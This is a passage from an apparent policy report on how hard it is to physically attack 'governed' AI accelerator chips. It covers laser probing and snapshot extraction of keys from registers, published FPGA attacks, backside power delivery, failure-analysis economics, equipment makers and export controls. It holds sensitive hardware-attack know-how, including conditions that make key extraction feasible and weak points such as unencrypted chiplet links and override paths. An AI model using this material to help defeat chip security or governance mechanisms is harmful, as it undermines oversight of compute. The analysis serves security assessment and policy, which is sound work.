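*Ultrafast Optical Probing of Laser Processing* (2025) gives the lower limit for ordinary optics as the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. In air the aperture can't exceed 1, so laser stations for advanced chips press a small dome, called a solid immersion lens, against the back of the silicon to raise it to about 3. For 1,300-nanometre light, the limit is then 1,300 / (2 × 3), or about 217 nanometres.

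A 217-nanometre laser spot spans four gates on a chip whose gates repeat every 50 nanometres. The 7 nm chip that Ravikumar and colleagues probed had more than 40 transistors in a cell of 670 by 480 nanometres, so the same spot there would cover four or five transistors and their reflections would arrive mixed together.

Shorter wavelengths help. At 785 nanometres, which Thermo Fisher Scientific offers for chips at 10 nm and below, the same formula gives 131 nanometres. But silicon absorbs this light, so the analyst has to thin the chip to less than 5 micrometres, a step that *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* described in 2023 as highly challenging and risky. A chip this thin also sheds heat poorly. *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (EDFA Magazine, 2026) reports that engineers at a users' meeting in November 2025 said thinning and heat often decide which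 wavelength they use.

Ravikumar and colleagues, some of them at AMD in Singapore, used software to simulate the signal that the laser spot should pick up at each position, and compared it with the measurements. This let them place the beam to within 10 nanometres and recover the signal of a gate about 18 times narrower than the spot. The recovered signal had a correlation of 97 per cent with the expected one for the largest structure they tried, but only 59 per cent for that gate. The simulation needs both the chip's layout and the electrical signals that the test should produce, which AMD has for its own chips but an attacker usually doesn't.

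Even manufacturers are finding the work harder. Operators have to align a blurred image with the design file, and *CAD Alignment Methodologies for Accurate and Reliable Optical Fault Isolation* (2025) reports that laser probing had already become less productive at 5 nm and was significantly worse at 3 nm.

An attacker's task is easier than a failure analyst's in one respect. The analyst has to find one bad transistor among its neighbours, whereas an attacker who wants a key only has to tell whether each memory cell holds a 0 or a 1. Several transistors change state together when a bit flips, so a blurred image of the whole group may be enough.

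A laser's resolution is no longer enough when its spot also covers the next cell. The densest on-chip memory of a 5 nm process stores a bit in about 0.021 square micrometres, while a 217-nanometre spot covers 0.037. Each reading would mix nearly two bits. Registers, which hold the values a circuit is working on, have larger cells, so a spot of this size would cover fewer of them at once.

### The 2020 snapshot study

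Krachenfels and colleagues tested how much an attacker could learn from a blurred image. They ran encryption circuits protected by masking on an Intel Cyclone IV, a 60 nm FPGA. Masking splits every secret bit into several random shares, and only all the shares together reveal the bit. Its security proofs assume that an attacker can observe only a limited number of points at a time, which is reasonable if the attacker has eight needles. Masking also defeats ordinary laser probing, which averages over many runs, because the shares change with every run.

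A snapshot needs only one run and shows every register in view. The team used an ordinary lens without a dome, which gave a resolution of about one micrometre, many times the size of a transistor. This was sufficient because the region that changed when a bit flipped measured about 7 by 9 micrometres. Imaging a block of 16 registers took 2.7 minutes, including refocusing. Reading a key took 65 minutes when it was split into three shares and 108 minutes when it was split into five, and image-processing software extracted every bit correctly. Each extra share therefore added a fixed amount of work, whereas it multiplies the work for attacks that rely on noisy measurements.

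In that experiment the researchers knew where the key registers were because they had placed them. In a second experiment, on a two-share design, they did not use their knowledge of which register was which. They photographed 45 blocks at 12 successive moments, which took 24 hours without an operator, and then used a logic solver to identify what each register held in under two hours. They still knew each step the circuit took to encrypt. They also supplied the chip's clock and could stop it at will, which the owner of a commercial accelerator usually can't do.

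### What later work has found

Later researchers have removed some of these conditions. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) used image recognition to read memory cells without knowledge of the layout. In *Chypnosis* (2025), Mitard, Monfared and colleagues recovered secrets from 28 nm FPGAs without access to the clock and without triggering the sensors meant to detect tampering. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2025), they also bypassed the alarm circuit of OpenTitan, an open-source security-chip design, running on an FPGA, and validated a fix.

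In its security bulletin *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, AMD accepts that two of its 28 nm product lines are probably vulnerable. As of the December 2025 revision, it was still investigating its newer families, including Versal, which TSMC makes on a 7 nm process.

AMD published two more bulletins in 2026 about optical attacks on the same 28 nm generation. *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) covers *Leakback CRC*, in which researchers recovered encrypted configuration data. Laser probing needs a signal that repeats, and an error-checking circuit on the chip provided one by repeatedly rereading the data. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) describes a similar leak while the chip reconfigures part of itself.

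In both bulletins, AMD places such attacks outside its threat model and advises customers to keep their systems physically secure. That advice is reasonable for a telecoms company guarding against break-ins, but it doesn't protect a governed chip, because the likely attacker is the chip's owner.

None of these attacks reached 7 nm or below. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) mentions optical readout of memory at 14 nm but describes seeing individual gates at 7 nm and below as very difficult. By a rough comparison, the region that revealed one bit in the 2020 study had room for about 63 spots side by side, while the 7 nm cell that Ravikumar and colleagues probed has room for about seven, even with the best lens. Reading registers on a 5 nm-class accelerator is therefore probably much harder than the published demonstrations, though nobody appears to have shown publicly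 that it fails.

Designers now build accelerators from several pieces of silicon, and the connections between those pieces may be easier targets than the registers. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) examined an AMD FPGA made of several pieces of silicon on a shared base. The transistors that drive the wires between the pieces were easier to probe than those inside them. Full laser power altered signal timing by only 0.792 picoseconds, too little to trigger the timing sensors that can protect against physical probes. A designer who sends a key or a licence decision unencrypted between two pieces would expose it where a laser can read it most easily.

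### What each tool requires

| | Nanoprober | Laser waveform or activity map | Laser snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the chip | Stripped to the contacts, not running | Powered and running, back exposed | Powered, with the values of interest held still, back exposed |
| Repetition | None | The same operation, often millions of times | None for a single reading |
| Knowledge of the layout | Needed to choose the transistor | Needed to choose the spot and, on dense chips, to separate mixed signals | Helpful, but researchers have managed without it |
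| Smallest target | One transistor | About 200 nm with infrared light, less with software | About 200 nm, or a whole memory cell |
| Result | Current and voltage curves | Signals over time, or places active at one frequency | Stored 0s and 1s |

Electron-beam probing falls between nanoprobing and laser probing. Kirby and Gu put its resolution at ten times that of optical methods. It works while the device is powered and connected to a tester, but the analyst must first cut away enough material for the beam to get near the transistors.

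Nanoprobing destroys the chip, so for someone attacking a governed chip, it makes sense for learning how the design works from a sacrificed unit. Laser probing can leave the chip working, so it also suits an attack that has to be repeated on each chip. During laser probing, the accelerator must run with its cooler removed, because the lens needs access to the surface the cooler normally covers. A chip that draws hundreds of watts would overheat quickly at full load.

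Designers can make laser attacks harder by limiting how long a secret is present and how often an attacker can repeat the measurement. A snapshot is unlikely to capture a key that stays in a register for only a few microseconds, behind working tamper sensors. An attacker has enough time if the key must stay in place for as long as the chip is unlocked, and the 2021 study of automatic extraction pointed out that some locking schemes work this way. A licence that the chip checks continuously against a stored secret could have the same weakness.

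Manufacturers also need access to their own chips. At the November 2025 users' meeting, engineers debated how to switch off a chip's security firmware during failure analysis without compromising the system. The options included controlled override paths. An override that lets a manufacturer's laboratory run repeated tests on a locked chip would also let an attacker run them, if the attacker found out how to use it.

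## Why do these machines keep up with the newest chips?

Chip features shrink every few years, and an instrument that nobody improved would soon be useless on new chips. Chipmakers pay for the improvements because they can't make money on a new process node until they know why so many of its first chips fail. Someone attacking a governed chip benefits from that spending without contributing to it.

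### Yield pays for the instruments

Yield is the number of working dies divided by the number that could fit on the wafer, according to IRDS's *Yield Enhancement* (2024). A die is the piece of silicon that becomes a chip. IRDS is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a planning document that industry experts write under the engineering society IEEE. The simplest model assumes that fatal defects land at random:

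Y = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies of 8 square centimetres, the size of a large accelerator. At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, two or three dies work. At 0.2, about 12 work, and at 0.1, about 27. The wafer costs the same to process in each case. Makers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the bad cores and selling a slower product, so they can sell more dies than these figures suggest.

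To reduce defects, engineers have to identify them. Factories inspect wafers during production, but Kirby and Gu report that more defects now show up only in the later electrical test. Many are subtle, such as a signal that arrives slightly late. An analyst has to trace each one to a transistor or wire and work out what went wrong, so that the factory can correct the process. Companies that design chips but don't manufacture them need the same evidence to get their supplier to fix a fault.

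Toolmakers build machines to meet this demand. In March 2026, ZEISS launched the Crossbeam 750, a dual-beam system, and illustrated it with slices of a 3 nm memory circuit (ZEISS, 2026). Semicon Leaders Asia's *Thermo Fisher Launches Helios MX1 to Transform Semiconductor Analysis* (2025) describes a plasma FIB for use inside the factory. Both announcements are sales material, so they are better evidence of what toolmakers expect to sell than of how well the machines work.

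### What the roadmaps add

Chipmakers also jointly tell toolmakers what they will need. The Electronic Device Failure Analysis Society (EDFAS), a branch of ASM International, set up a roadmap committee in 2020, according to Narang (2025) in *International Roadmap for Failure Analysis*. The committee's mandate, as described in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, is to identify the industry's technical gaps each year and then look for solutions with equipment providers and university laboratories. The council for single dies looks five years ahead. Its members in 2023 included engineers from Google, Qualcomm, AMD, Nvidia and Intel, companies that buy the machines or depend on others that do.

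In 2025 the committee's work became the International Roadmap for Failure Analysis. EDFA Magazine reported that more than 50 experts from over 30 companies and institutions contribute, and that equipment manufacturers have joined the roadmap's councils for the first time. The group also lobbies for public funding.

The IRDS is weaker evidence. Its yield chapter treats root-cause analysis as the way to learn quickly, but deals mostly with contamination by particles, gases and chemicals. Its measurement chapter, *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2024 Metrology* (Obeng, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025), is partly a guide for equipment manufacturers. According to slides from an advisory committee at NIST, the US standards agency, measurement takes a growing share of the steps, equipment and cost of advanced manufacturing. Measurement includes far more than failure analysis, so we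 can't tell from this how much of the money goes into better ion beams.

Some people who write these roadmaps think the machines are falling behind. Lesly Endrinal, who leads silicon failure analysis engineering at Google and co-wrote the 2023 roadmap for single dies, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Failure to Launch* (March 2025) that "failure analysis is not advancing as fast as the technology itself". She was arguing that companies should design chips with debugging in mind, and the article also reports longer debugging cycles and slower gains in yield. Demand from chipmakers will probably still produce a usable instrument for each node, but it may arrive late and take longer to find each fault.

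### Backside power delivery

Backside power delivery is the hardest current test of the economic argument because it moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, the side through which engineers inspect the circuits with lasers. In an ordinary chip, power and signal wiring share one stack above the transistors and compete for space. With backside power, the factory builds the transistors and signal wiring, bonds the wafer face down to a carrier wafer, removes most of the original silicon, and lays the power wiring on the exposed back.

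Chipmakers accept the extra steps to improve performance. According to Electronics360, the separation reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. In its paper for the VLSI Symposium (2026), TSMC claims that its A16 process is faster and up to 10 per cent denser than N2P, a 2 nm process without backside power. The paper's title lists AI as an intended use.

The finished chip has metal on both sides of its transistors. *Failure Analysis in the AI Era*, a set of slides by Nvidia vice president Chambers, shows such a chip inside a package, with the carrier silicon on top, followed by the signal wiring, the transistors and the power wiring, which connects to the package below. Laser light from above hits the signal wiring, and the faint glow of a switching transistor can't get out. Chambers describes the previous twenty-odd years as a golden age of optical methods and writes that the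 industry is now reinventing fault isolation, the work of narrowing down where a defect lies.

Intel already makes chips with backside power, and TSMC is close to doing so. Wallstreetcn's *Tailored for AI High-Performance Computing, TSMC's 1.6nm-class A16 Process Targets Mass Production* (2026) reported in August that TSMC had finished developing A16 and that mass production was due in the fourth quarter. According to Digital Citizen's *TSMC’s A16 node brings backside power to its Angstrom era chips*, products using it, including AI accelerators, are expected in 2027 or 2028. Until then, backside power won't be a barrier to attacks on TSMC-made accelerators.

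### How failure analysts have responded

The main replacement for the laser is the electron beam. When the beam hits a wire, it knocks out electrons, and a wire at a higher voltage pulls more of them back. A detector therefore counts fewer electrons from a wire carrying a 1 than from a wire carrying a 0. Engineers used this method in the 1990s, before manufacturers began mounting chips face down in their packages and lasers became the usual tool.

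The 2023 roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis described electron-beam probing as "making a comeback". The drawbacks it listed were that preparing the sample takes a lot of work, that the chip has to run in a vacuum, where air can't cool it, and that there was no good way to connect the chip to a tester. Chambers shows a design that docks the tester, the circuit board and a cooling layer to the vacuum chamber, and notes that significant development is still under way.

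Intel engineers were already presenting work on their own version of backside power in October 2024 (Huening, Tong and colleagues, 2024, *E-Beaming Probing and E-beam-Assisted Devices Alteration (EADA) for Fault Isolation in PowerVia*). A year later, Ke, Tsai and Lin (2025) presented electron-beam probing of an A16 device in *Die Level Fault Isolation*. Two of them work for TSMC and the third for Thermo Fisher, so the toolmaker was working on A16 silicon about a year before the planned start of mass production, as we would expect from the economic argument.

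The beam still needs a clear path to its target. On older designs, analysts could thin the silicon further. Zhang wrote in *The EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap Die-Level Post-Isolation Domain Technical Summary* that electron beams and finer optical methods were creating demand for ever thinner silicon, or none at all. Backside power rules out such thinning, so Thermo Fisher proposes opening a small window with a FIB.

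Chambers considers probing with an electron beam through small FIB holes from the front, and also from the back, where the beam could show the state of single transistors. Probing from the back would first require rebuilding the package, though, and vital wiring may be in the way. He expects electron beams to replace laser probing only partially.

Other methods don't need a clear view of the transistors:

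- **Heat.** Heat passes through metal, although the method works less well the deeper the source lies. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) reports that a thermal camera found faults in a 2 nm chip with backside power while a tester ran customised patterns on it.
- **X-rays.** A focused X-ray beam can disturb transistors beneath metal or in a stacked die, and an analyst can watch for the spot where this changes a test result. *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* (2026) covers the technique. Chambers puts its promised resolution at about a micrometre and notes that most of the disturbance remains after the beam has moved on.
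- **Terahertz pulses.** An instrument sends a pulse down a wire and uses the reflection to work out where the wire is broken. It is common for package faults but rare inside a die, where White, Alton and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Developments in EOTPR Towards a Fully Automated Tool*, describe two cases. The instrument's maker published that work.

These methods are good for finding roughly where a fault is, but much less useful for stealing a key, because a square micrometre of the densest 5 nm memory holds nearly 50 bits.

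Designers can also build access into the chip. Most chips have a test mode that links their registers into long chains, so a tester can load a value into every register, run the circuit briefly and read the results out. Software then compares the wrong results with the design and identifies the likely sources of the fault. Siemens claims in *Scan diagnosis* that its newest algorithms cut analysis time by up to 90 per cent, and says the technique is becoming essential with backside power. Chambers would also like designers to add "signal risers", which would make buried signals easier to reach.

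### What the factory knows and an outsider doesn't

Analysts do all of this work with the chipmaker's help, and an instrument that can analyze the newest chips for their maker may be much less useful to anyone else. The maker's analysts have the layout files, the test modes, known-good chips, and plenty of dies they can destroy.

Layout files matter more for chips with backside power than they did for earlier ones. On those, an analyst could scan a laser across the back and look for activity. With backside power, an analyst using a FIB and an electron beam has to decide where to cut before seeing any signal, and a hole in the wrong place can sever a wire the chip needs. According to Chambers, even Nvidia needs new design software to direct its analysts to the right locations.

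Test modes are almost as important, because many measurements require a chip to repeat the same operation many times. According to the 2023 roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, a newer test architecture keeps analysts from looping or changing patterns on the fly, so they need custom patterns. An outsider would not have these patterns and could not run them if the maker had locked the test mode.

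A known-good sample gives the manufacturer less of an advantage over an attacker. Analysts compare it with a faulty unit to find the difference, but an attacker's chip isn't faulty, and the attacker can buy several. The manufacturer can also practise on dies that failed testing and would otherwise be scrap. An attacker has to sacrifice accelerators that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, though a state could afford dozens.

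The lack of design knowledge is therefore the serious obstacle, but an attacker has to overcome it only once per design. Backside power does little to prevent that, because stripping a chip and imaging it with an SEM destroys it anyway, and the power wiring only adds a few layers to remove. Stolen design files or a recruited engineer would make even that work unnecessary.

Some researchers think the gap is already small. Asadizanjani, a University of Florida engineer, argues in *Electron Beam Probing (EBP)* (2024), an article on chips below 7 nm, that an adversary needs only ordinary failure-analysis equipment and an SEM with electrical connections, and could extract data within days. He cites successful probing of working transistors, but no case of a secret being taken from a commercial chip with backside power. His estimate is plausible for an attacker who already has the design, but optimistic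 for one starting from nothing, because it leaves out the time needed to learn where the data is.

Over a longer period, the record favours the attacker. *Special session* (2021), a review of attacks through the back of the chip, describes two decades in which researchers turned failure-analysis techniques against chips' protections. Laser probing was one of these techniques, and attackers later learned to use it on some targets without the chip's layout. Electron-beam probing could also become an attack technique, though probably years after chipmakers have it working.

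### What it would cost to remove access on purpose

Chip designers could try to keep the gap open by leaving out signal risers, excluding sensitive registers from the test chains and burying the important wires in the lowest layers. Toolmakers would still improve their beams, because other chips would need them, but the beams would be harder to aim at these chips.

Doing this across a whole accelerator would be ruinously expensive. No public source says how much yield a maker would lose, but the model above gives a sense of scale. If engineers without access got stuck at 0.2 defects per square centimetre instead of reaching 0.1, each wafer would produce about 12 perfect dies instead of 27. Semiconductor Engineering predicts project delays and rising costs wherever debugging features are missing.

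A governance function needs far less room. In a block of one square millimetre, a density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre would ruin about one die in a thousand, so losing the ability to diagnose random defects there would do little harm. A design error is a bigger risk, since it could disable the block on every chip and engineers would have few ways to find it. The maker would also struggle to check that the function works before shipping the chip.

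Chipmakers can compromise by keeping full access in the factory and locking it permanently before sale. They then keep most of what they learn about yield, but they have more trouble diagnosing chips that customers return, and attackers will try to undo the lock.

Designers could also add a physical shield to the back, but Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) found that the few proposed protections for that side were expensive, incompatible with current manufacturing and not commercially available. Backside power, which designers adopt for speed, provides a partial shield at no extra cost. Its security value will fall as chipmakers get better at inspecting the circuits behind it, which they must do to sell the chips.

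## Who makes the equipment, and how concentrated is the supply?

Five companies make most of the world's electron microscopes: Thermo Fisher Scientific in the United States, JEOL and Hitachi High-Tech in Japan, Zeiss in Germany and Tescan in the Czech Republic. *Electron Microscopy Market*, a sales forecast by MarketsandMarkets, lists the same five as the major makers. All five also sell dual-beam systems. Smaller firms, some of them in other countries, make nanoprobers and laser probing stations. A government that wants to restrict one of these machines needs the agreement of every country with a capable supplier, and the number of such countries varies widely by machine.

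### How good the market-share figures are

The best public figures on market share come from an investigation by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) into Thermo Fisher's 2018 agreement to buy Gatan, an American maker of cameras and filters for electron microscopes, for about $925 million. The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Thermo Fisher Scientific Inc. of the electron microscope peripherals* (2019) gives ranges for each maker's share of worldwide sales in 2017, based on the merging companies' estimates. Thermo Fisher had 60 to 70 per cent of sales of transmission electron microscopes (TEMs), and no maker of scanning electron microscopes (SEMs) had more than 30 per cent of sales in that market.

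These figures are old, and they count microscopes for biology and materials research as well as for chips, so they can't be used to work out any manufacturer's share of failure-analysis sales. They are still useful because many of the machines sold in 2017 are probably still running. The CMA put the typical life of an electron microscope at about ten years.

There are no comparable figures for FIBs, nanoprobers or laser stations. Spirox's *Electrical Failure Analysis (EFA)* says Hamamatsu Photonics, a Japanese optics company, has the largest customer base in the semiconductor and display industries, but it gives no number, and Spirox distributes Hamamatsu's machines.

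Market-research firms disagree widely about the total size of the electron microscope market. For 2025, DIResearch's *Global Electron Microscope Competitive Landscape* (2025) gives $1.09 billion, MarketsandMarkets gives $1.61 billion and 360iResearch's *Electron Microscope Market by Product Type, Technology, Resolution, Application Areas, End-use Industry* gives $3.51 billion. Tescan expected revenue of $191 million that year, according to Shimadzu's *Acquisition of Tescan* (2025). That would be 17 per cent of the smallest estimate and 5 per cent of the largest, so a market share based on these estimates means very little.

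The table therefore gives shares only for SEMs and TEMs. The last column is a judgement about how many firms a buyer could realistically turn to for work on advanced chips.

| Machine | Main makers outside China | Share of world sales | Serious suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEM | Thermo Fisher (US), JEOL and Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | CMA, for 2017: Thermo Fisher 60–70%, JEOL 20–30%, Hitachi 5–10%, Nion (US) under 5% | Three, one of them dominant |
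| SEM | JEOL and Hitachi High-Tech (Japan), Zeiss (Germany), Thermo Fisher (US), Tescan (Czech Republic) | CMA, for 2017: JEOL, Hitachi and Zeiss 20–30% each, Thermo Fisher 10–20%, Tescan 5–10%, others 10–20% | Five or more |
| Dual-beam system with gallium | The same five | No reliable figure | Five |
| Plasma FIB | Thermo Fisher (US), Tescan (Czech Republic) | No reliable figure | Two |
| FIB built for circuit edit | Thermo Fisher (US) | No reliable figure | One |
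| Large-area or multi-beam SEM | Raith and Zeiss (Germany) | No reliable figure | Two, but an ordinary SEM can do the work slowly |
| Nanoprober | Thermo Fisher (US), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan), Kleindiek and SmarAct (Germany), Imina (Switzerland) | No reliable figure | Five or so |
| Laser probing and emission microscope | Hamamatsu (Japan), Thermo Fisher and Checkpoint (US), Semicaps (Singapore) | No reliable figure | Four |

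### Ion beams and the rise of Thermo Fisher

Thermo Fisher entered this business by buying FEI, a microscope company based in Hillsboro, Oregon (Irish merger notice, CCPC 2017). It completed the purchase in September 2016, gaining TEMs, SEMs and FIBs (CMA, *Anticipated acquisition by Thermo Fisher Scientific Inc of Gatan*, 2019). FEI had just bought DCG Systems, a Californian maker of circuit-edit FIBs, laser probing stations and nanoprobers. One American company therefore now sells almost every type of machine that an invasive attack on an advanced chip requires.

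The DCG purchase also put the two best-known lines of circuit-edit machines under one owner. Circuit edit is the closest of these categories to a monopoly. A buyer who could not get a dedicated machine could still attempt edits on a dual-beam system from Zeiss, Hitachi, JEOL or Tescan, but without some of the specialised gases, cameras and navigation that make the work reliable.

Even fewer firms make machines with finer beams. Zeiss has long been the only commercial maker of helium and neon machines, and zeroK NanoTech, a small company in Maryland, builds the caesium one. An attacker whose target lies in the upper wiring doesn't need any of these beams.

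Xenon plasma machines come mainly from Thermo Fisher and Tescan. According to DIGITIMES, the uses of Tescan's newest model include delayering, TEM sample preparation and nanoprobing inside the chamber, so one machine from the Czech company can both remove a chip's layers and measure its transistors.

### Electron microscopes

SEMs are the hardest of these machines to restrict. Firms outside the five large makers had 10 to 20 per cent of sales in 2017, and universities, hospitals and steelworks all buy SEMs. Japanese suppliers are still improving theirs. In October 2025, Hitachi High-Tech launched the SU9600, a flagship SEM that resolves details smaller than a nanometre (Hitachi High-Tech, 2025). JEOL's stated aim is to become the top partner for semiconductor analysis, according to *日本電子 統合報告書 2025*, Hitotsubashi University's review of the company's annual report.

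The supply of TEMs is much more concentrated. The CMA provisionally found that barriers to entering the TEM market were high, because a newcomer needs to obtain cameras, filters and software and make them work together. Few firms have tried to enter. In January 2024, South China Morning Post's *China enters hi-tech imaging race with new ‘core’ electron microscope* reported that a laboratory in Guangzhou had built China's first TEM, and still named JEOL, Hitachi and FEI as the major global manufacturers.

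Even where several makers exist, a buyer with exact requirements may have little choice. The CMA heard that a customer's call for bids typically drew two to five offers, not all of them credible. The limited choice is less of an obstacle to a buyer who will accept a slightly worse machine, as an attacker often would.

Mapping a whole chip is a specialised use of the SEM. Raith, in Dortmund, makes machines that write tiny patterns with electron and ion beams, which requires a stage whose position is known very precisely. It also sells an SEM with such a stage for imaging whole chips, including for reverse engineering. Zeiss sells a multi-beam SEM with up to 91 beams, and Delmic, in Delft, sells another aimed mainly at biologists. Restricting these machines would slow an attacker who had to map a whole chip, but not one who needed only a small block.

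### Nanoprobers

Thermo Fisher and Hitachi sell complete nanoprobing stations. Kleindiek and SmarAct in Germany and Imina in Switzerland sell sets of needle positioners that customers can install in an SEM. A laboratory that already has a good SEM needs only the positioners, which are small and come from firms much smaller than Thermo Fisher.

South Korea is likely to join the list. In April 2026 Park Systems, a Korean maker of atomic-force microscopes, bought Rocky Mountain Nanotechnology, a Salt Lake City firm that makes solid platinum tips with radii as small as 10 nanometres. Park Systems (2026) says the tips suit the nanoprobing systems it is developing, and that it will build its own tip factory in South Korea using the American firm's technology. The supply of these tips, a critical part, will then depend less on the United States.

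### Laser stations

Hamamatsu's main product in this field is the PHEMOS-X, an expandable emission microscope for failure analysis (Hamamatsu Photonics, 2020). According to *Hamamatsu Photonics PHEMOS-X*, a listing by the distributor 東機通商, it can hold two cameras and up to seven light sources, including one for laser probing. The researchers who took snapshots of an FPGA's registers in 2020 used an older model from the same family. Hamamatsu Photonics reports in its *President's Message* that investment in generative AI is raising demand for its failure-analysis systems.

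Its American competitors are Thermo Fisher and Checkpoint Technologies, a specialist firm in San Jose, California, founded in 1995. Checkpoint claimed in a press release that its visible-light lens had more than twice the resolution of an infrared lens on 16 nm chips, and advertised the lens for nodes down to 5 nm.

The fourth maker is Semicaps, in Singapore. According to *SEMICAPS Pte Ltd*, a listing by another distributor, JP Kummer, a large manufacturer had approved the company's laser microscope for 14 nm products and GlobalFoundries was using a Semicaps system. The listing is undated and 14 nm is several generations old, so Semicaps may have advanced since. The business database EMIS records it as wholly owned by a Singapore holding company, SCPL Semiconductor Test & Inspection. A control that covered only American and Japanese laser stations would send buyers to Semicaps.

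### Parts that come from fewer firms

Gatan is the clearest bottleneck. It makes energy filters, which sort the electrons that have passed through a sample by how much energy they lost. This sharpens the image and identifies the elements present. In 2019 Gatan was the only independent supplier, and it sold filters for TEMs from Thermo Fisher, JEOL and Hitachi. The CMA found that JEOL made a filter for some of its own models, Hitachi and Nion made their own spectrometers, and CEOS, a scientific-instruments firm, was expected to enter the market. It judged that these alternatives would not make up for the loss of competition.

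The regulator worried that Thermo Fisher would withhold Gatan's parts from its Japanese competitors or supply them on worse terms. Thermo Fisher abandoned the purchase after the provisional findings, and another American group, Ametek, bought Gatan. The US government could also restrict the supply of these parts, which gives it some leverage over Japanese TEMs. That leverage is of limited use against invasive attacks, because attackers seldom need a TEM and can manage without a filter for most purposes. Gatan's most specialised cameras, which detect electrons directly, are used mainly by biologists whose samples would be destroyed by a stronger beam.

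The Tescan group makes its own ion sources and the columns that focus the beam. It took its present form in 2013, when the Czech SEM maker merged with Orsay Physics, a French specialist in focused ion beams. According to White & Case, a law firm that advised on a later sale, factories in Brno and in Fuveau, France, handle all of Tescan's production. The Czech and French governments could therefore each interrupt the supply of its ion-beam machines.

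Little public evidence exists on the other makers' columns and sources. Gallium sources are relatively simple, but they wear out, so every maker needs a steady supply. Plasma sources are harder to build, which helps explain why fewer companies sell plasma machines.

The solid immersion lenses on laser stations don't seem to come from a single supplier. Hamamatsu makes its own, and Display Week's *Checkpoint Technologies* lists several types among that company's products. Hamamatsu is also strong in the stations' other optical parts. It has long made light detectors, and in 2025 it set up a laser division that includes NKT Photonics, a Danish laser maker it had bought, according to Hamamatsu Photonics' *事業説明会（レーザ事業）* (2026).

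### Tescan's new owner

The largest recent change of ownership is the sale of Tescan to Shimadzu, a Japanese maker of scientific instruments that had no electron microscopes of its own. The American investment firm Carlyle bought Tescan in 2022 and agreed to sell it in December 2025. Shimadzu (2026) reports that it completed the purchase on 10 July 2026 for $711 million. White & Case values the deal at $850 million, but that is enterprise value, which normally counts a company's debts as well as its shares.

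Tescan keeps its headquarters in Brno, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Tescan Joins Shimadzu Group to Accelerate Innovation and Deliver Greater Value* (2026), and a Shimadzu executive now chairs its board. The Shimadzu presentation lists two expected benefits that matter for export controls: selling more Tescan machines in Asia, where Shimadzu's sales network is strongest, and making some of them in Shimadzu's own factories. Machines built in Japan would no longer need Czech permission for export, but would need Japanese permission if Japan controlled them.

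Three of the five large makers now have Japanese owners. On the 2017 figures, those three together had between 45 and 70 per cent of SEM sales.

Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tescan News & Updates*, an automated news tracker and so a weak source, reports that Tescan also acquired FemtoInnovations, a laser firm, and opened a laboratory in Seoul to expand its failure-analysis business.

### Which governments would have to agree

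Japan and the United States matter most because either country could supply almost everything an attacker needs. A buyer denied US exports could get an SEM, a TEM, a dual-beam system and a nanoprober from Hitachi and a laser station from Hamamatsu, and would lack only the best circuit-edit and plasma machines. If Japan blocked exports instead, the buyer could get everything from Thermo Fisher.

Germany comes next. Zeiss sells SEMs and dual-beam systems, and other German firms sell nanoprobers and chip-imaging SEMs, but Germany has no large maker of TEMs or laser stations. The Czech Republic has Tescan and the Brno factory that Thermo Fisher took over from FEI, which also had a factory in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands. Thermo Fisher is based in the United States, but it ships some of its microscopes from Europe, so the Dutch and Czech governments also have a say over those exports.

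France, Singapore, Switzerland and South Korea each matter for one or two products. That makes nine governments in all, although no single machine needs all nine:

- For TEMs, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would cover nearly all sales.
- For plasma FIBs, the United States, the Czech Republic and France would probably be enough, with Japan to cover any that Shimadzu makes at home.
- For laser stations, the United States, Japan and Singapore would have to agree.
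- For nanoprobers, Germany and Switzerland would have to join the United States and Japan, and South Korea would too once Park Systems starts selling its own.
- For SEMs, even all nine would leave gaps, because so many smaller firms make them.

Each of these governments would be asking its own companies to give up sales. In 2018 China accounted for 46 per cent of Thermo Fisher's £3.6 billion of revenue in Asia and the Pacific, according to the CMA, or nearly a tenth of the company's total. That figure covers everything Thermo Fisher sells, including test tubes, so it is a poor guide to microscope sales alone. A small firm such as Semicaps or Imina has fewer other products to make up for lost sales, and its government has less reason than the US government to accept the loss to protect chips that an American company designs.

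## Which governments have built the capability?

The US government is the only one that has openly paid for machines to take apart, image and rewire advanced chips. A few other states own laboratories that could do much of this work. For the rest, one can only infer their capability from the industries they have.

Evidence about state capability comes in three grades. The best is a declared programme with published targets, dates and contractors, although this proves only intent and spending. The next is a laboratory known to own the machines, which proves that the means exist but not what the staff use them for. Leaks and inference are the weakest. A leak shows what some officials wanted at one moment, and inference suggests only what a country should be able to do.

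Governments usually describe the work as hardware assurance, which means checking that a chip matches its design. They worry that a foreign factory might add a hidden circuit. To find one, an inspector has to map the chip's wiring and work out what it does. Someone looking for the governance function in an accelerator has to do the same.

### The declared American programmes

In September 2009, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, asked for proposals for a programme called Circuit Analysis Tools. According to IARPA's *CAT*, analysis tools had fallen behind the chips, and the programme would ensure that "the government's capabilities keep pace with Moore's Law", the steady shrinking of transistors. The programme covered circuit edit, fault isolation, logic analysis and fast imaging, and the sample preparation each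 requires. In phase 1, IARPA wanted a laboratory platform that worked at 22 nm, a node the industry was still developing, and in phase 2 a prototype that worked at 11 nm. It also wanted the tools to work on stacked dies.

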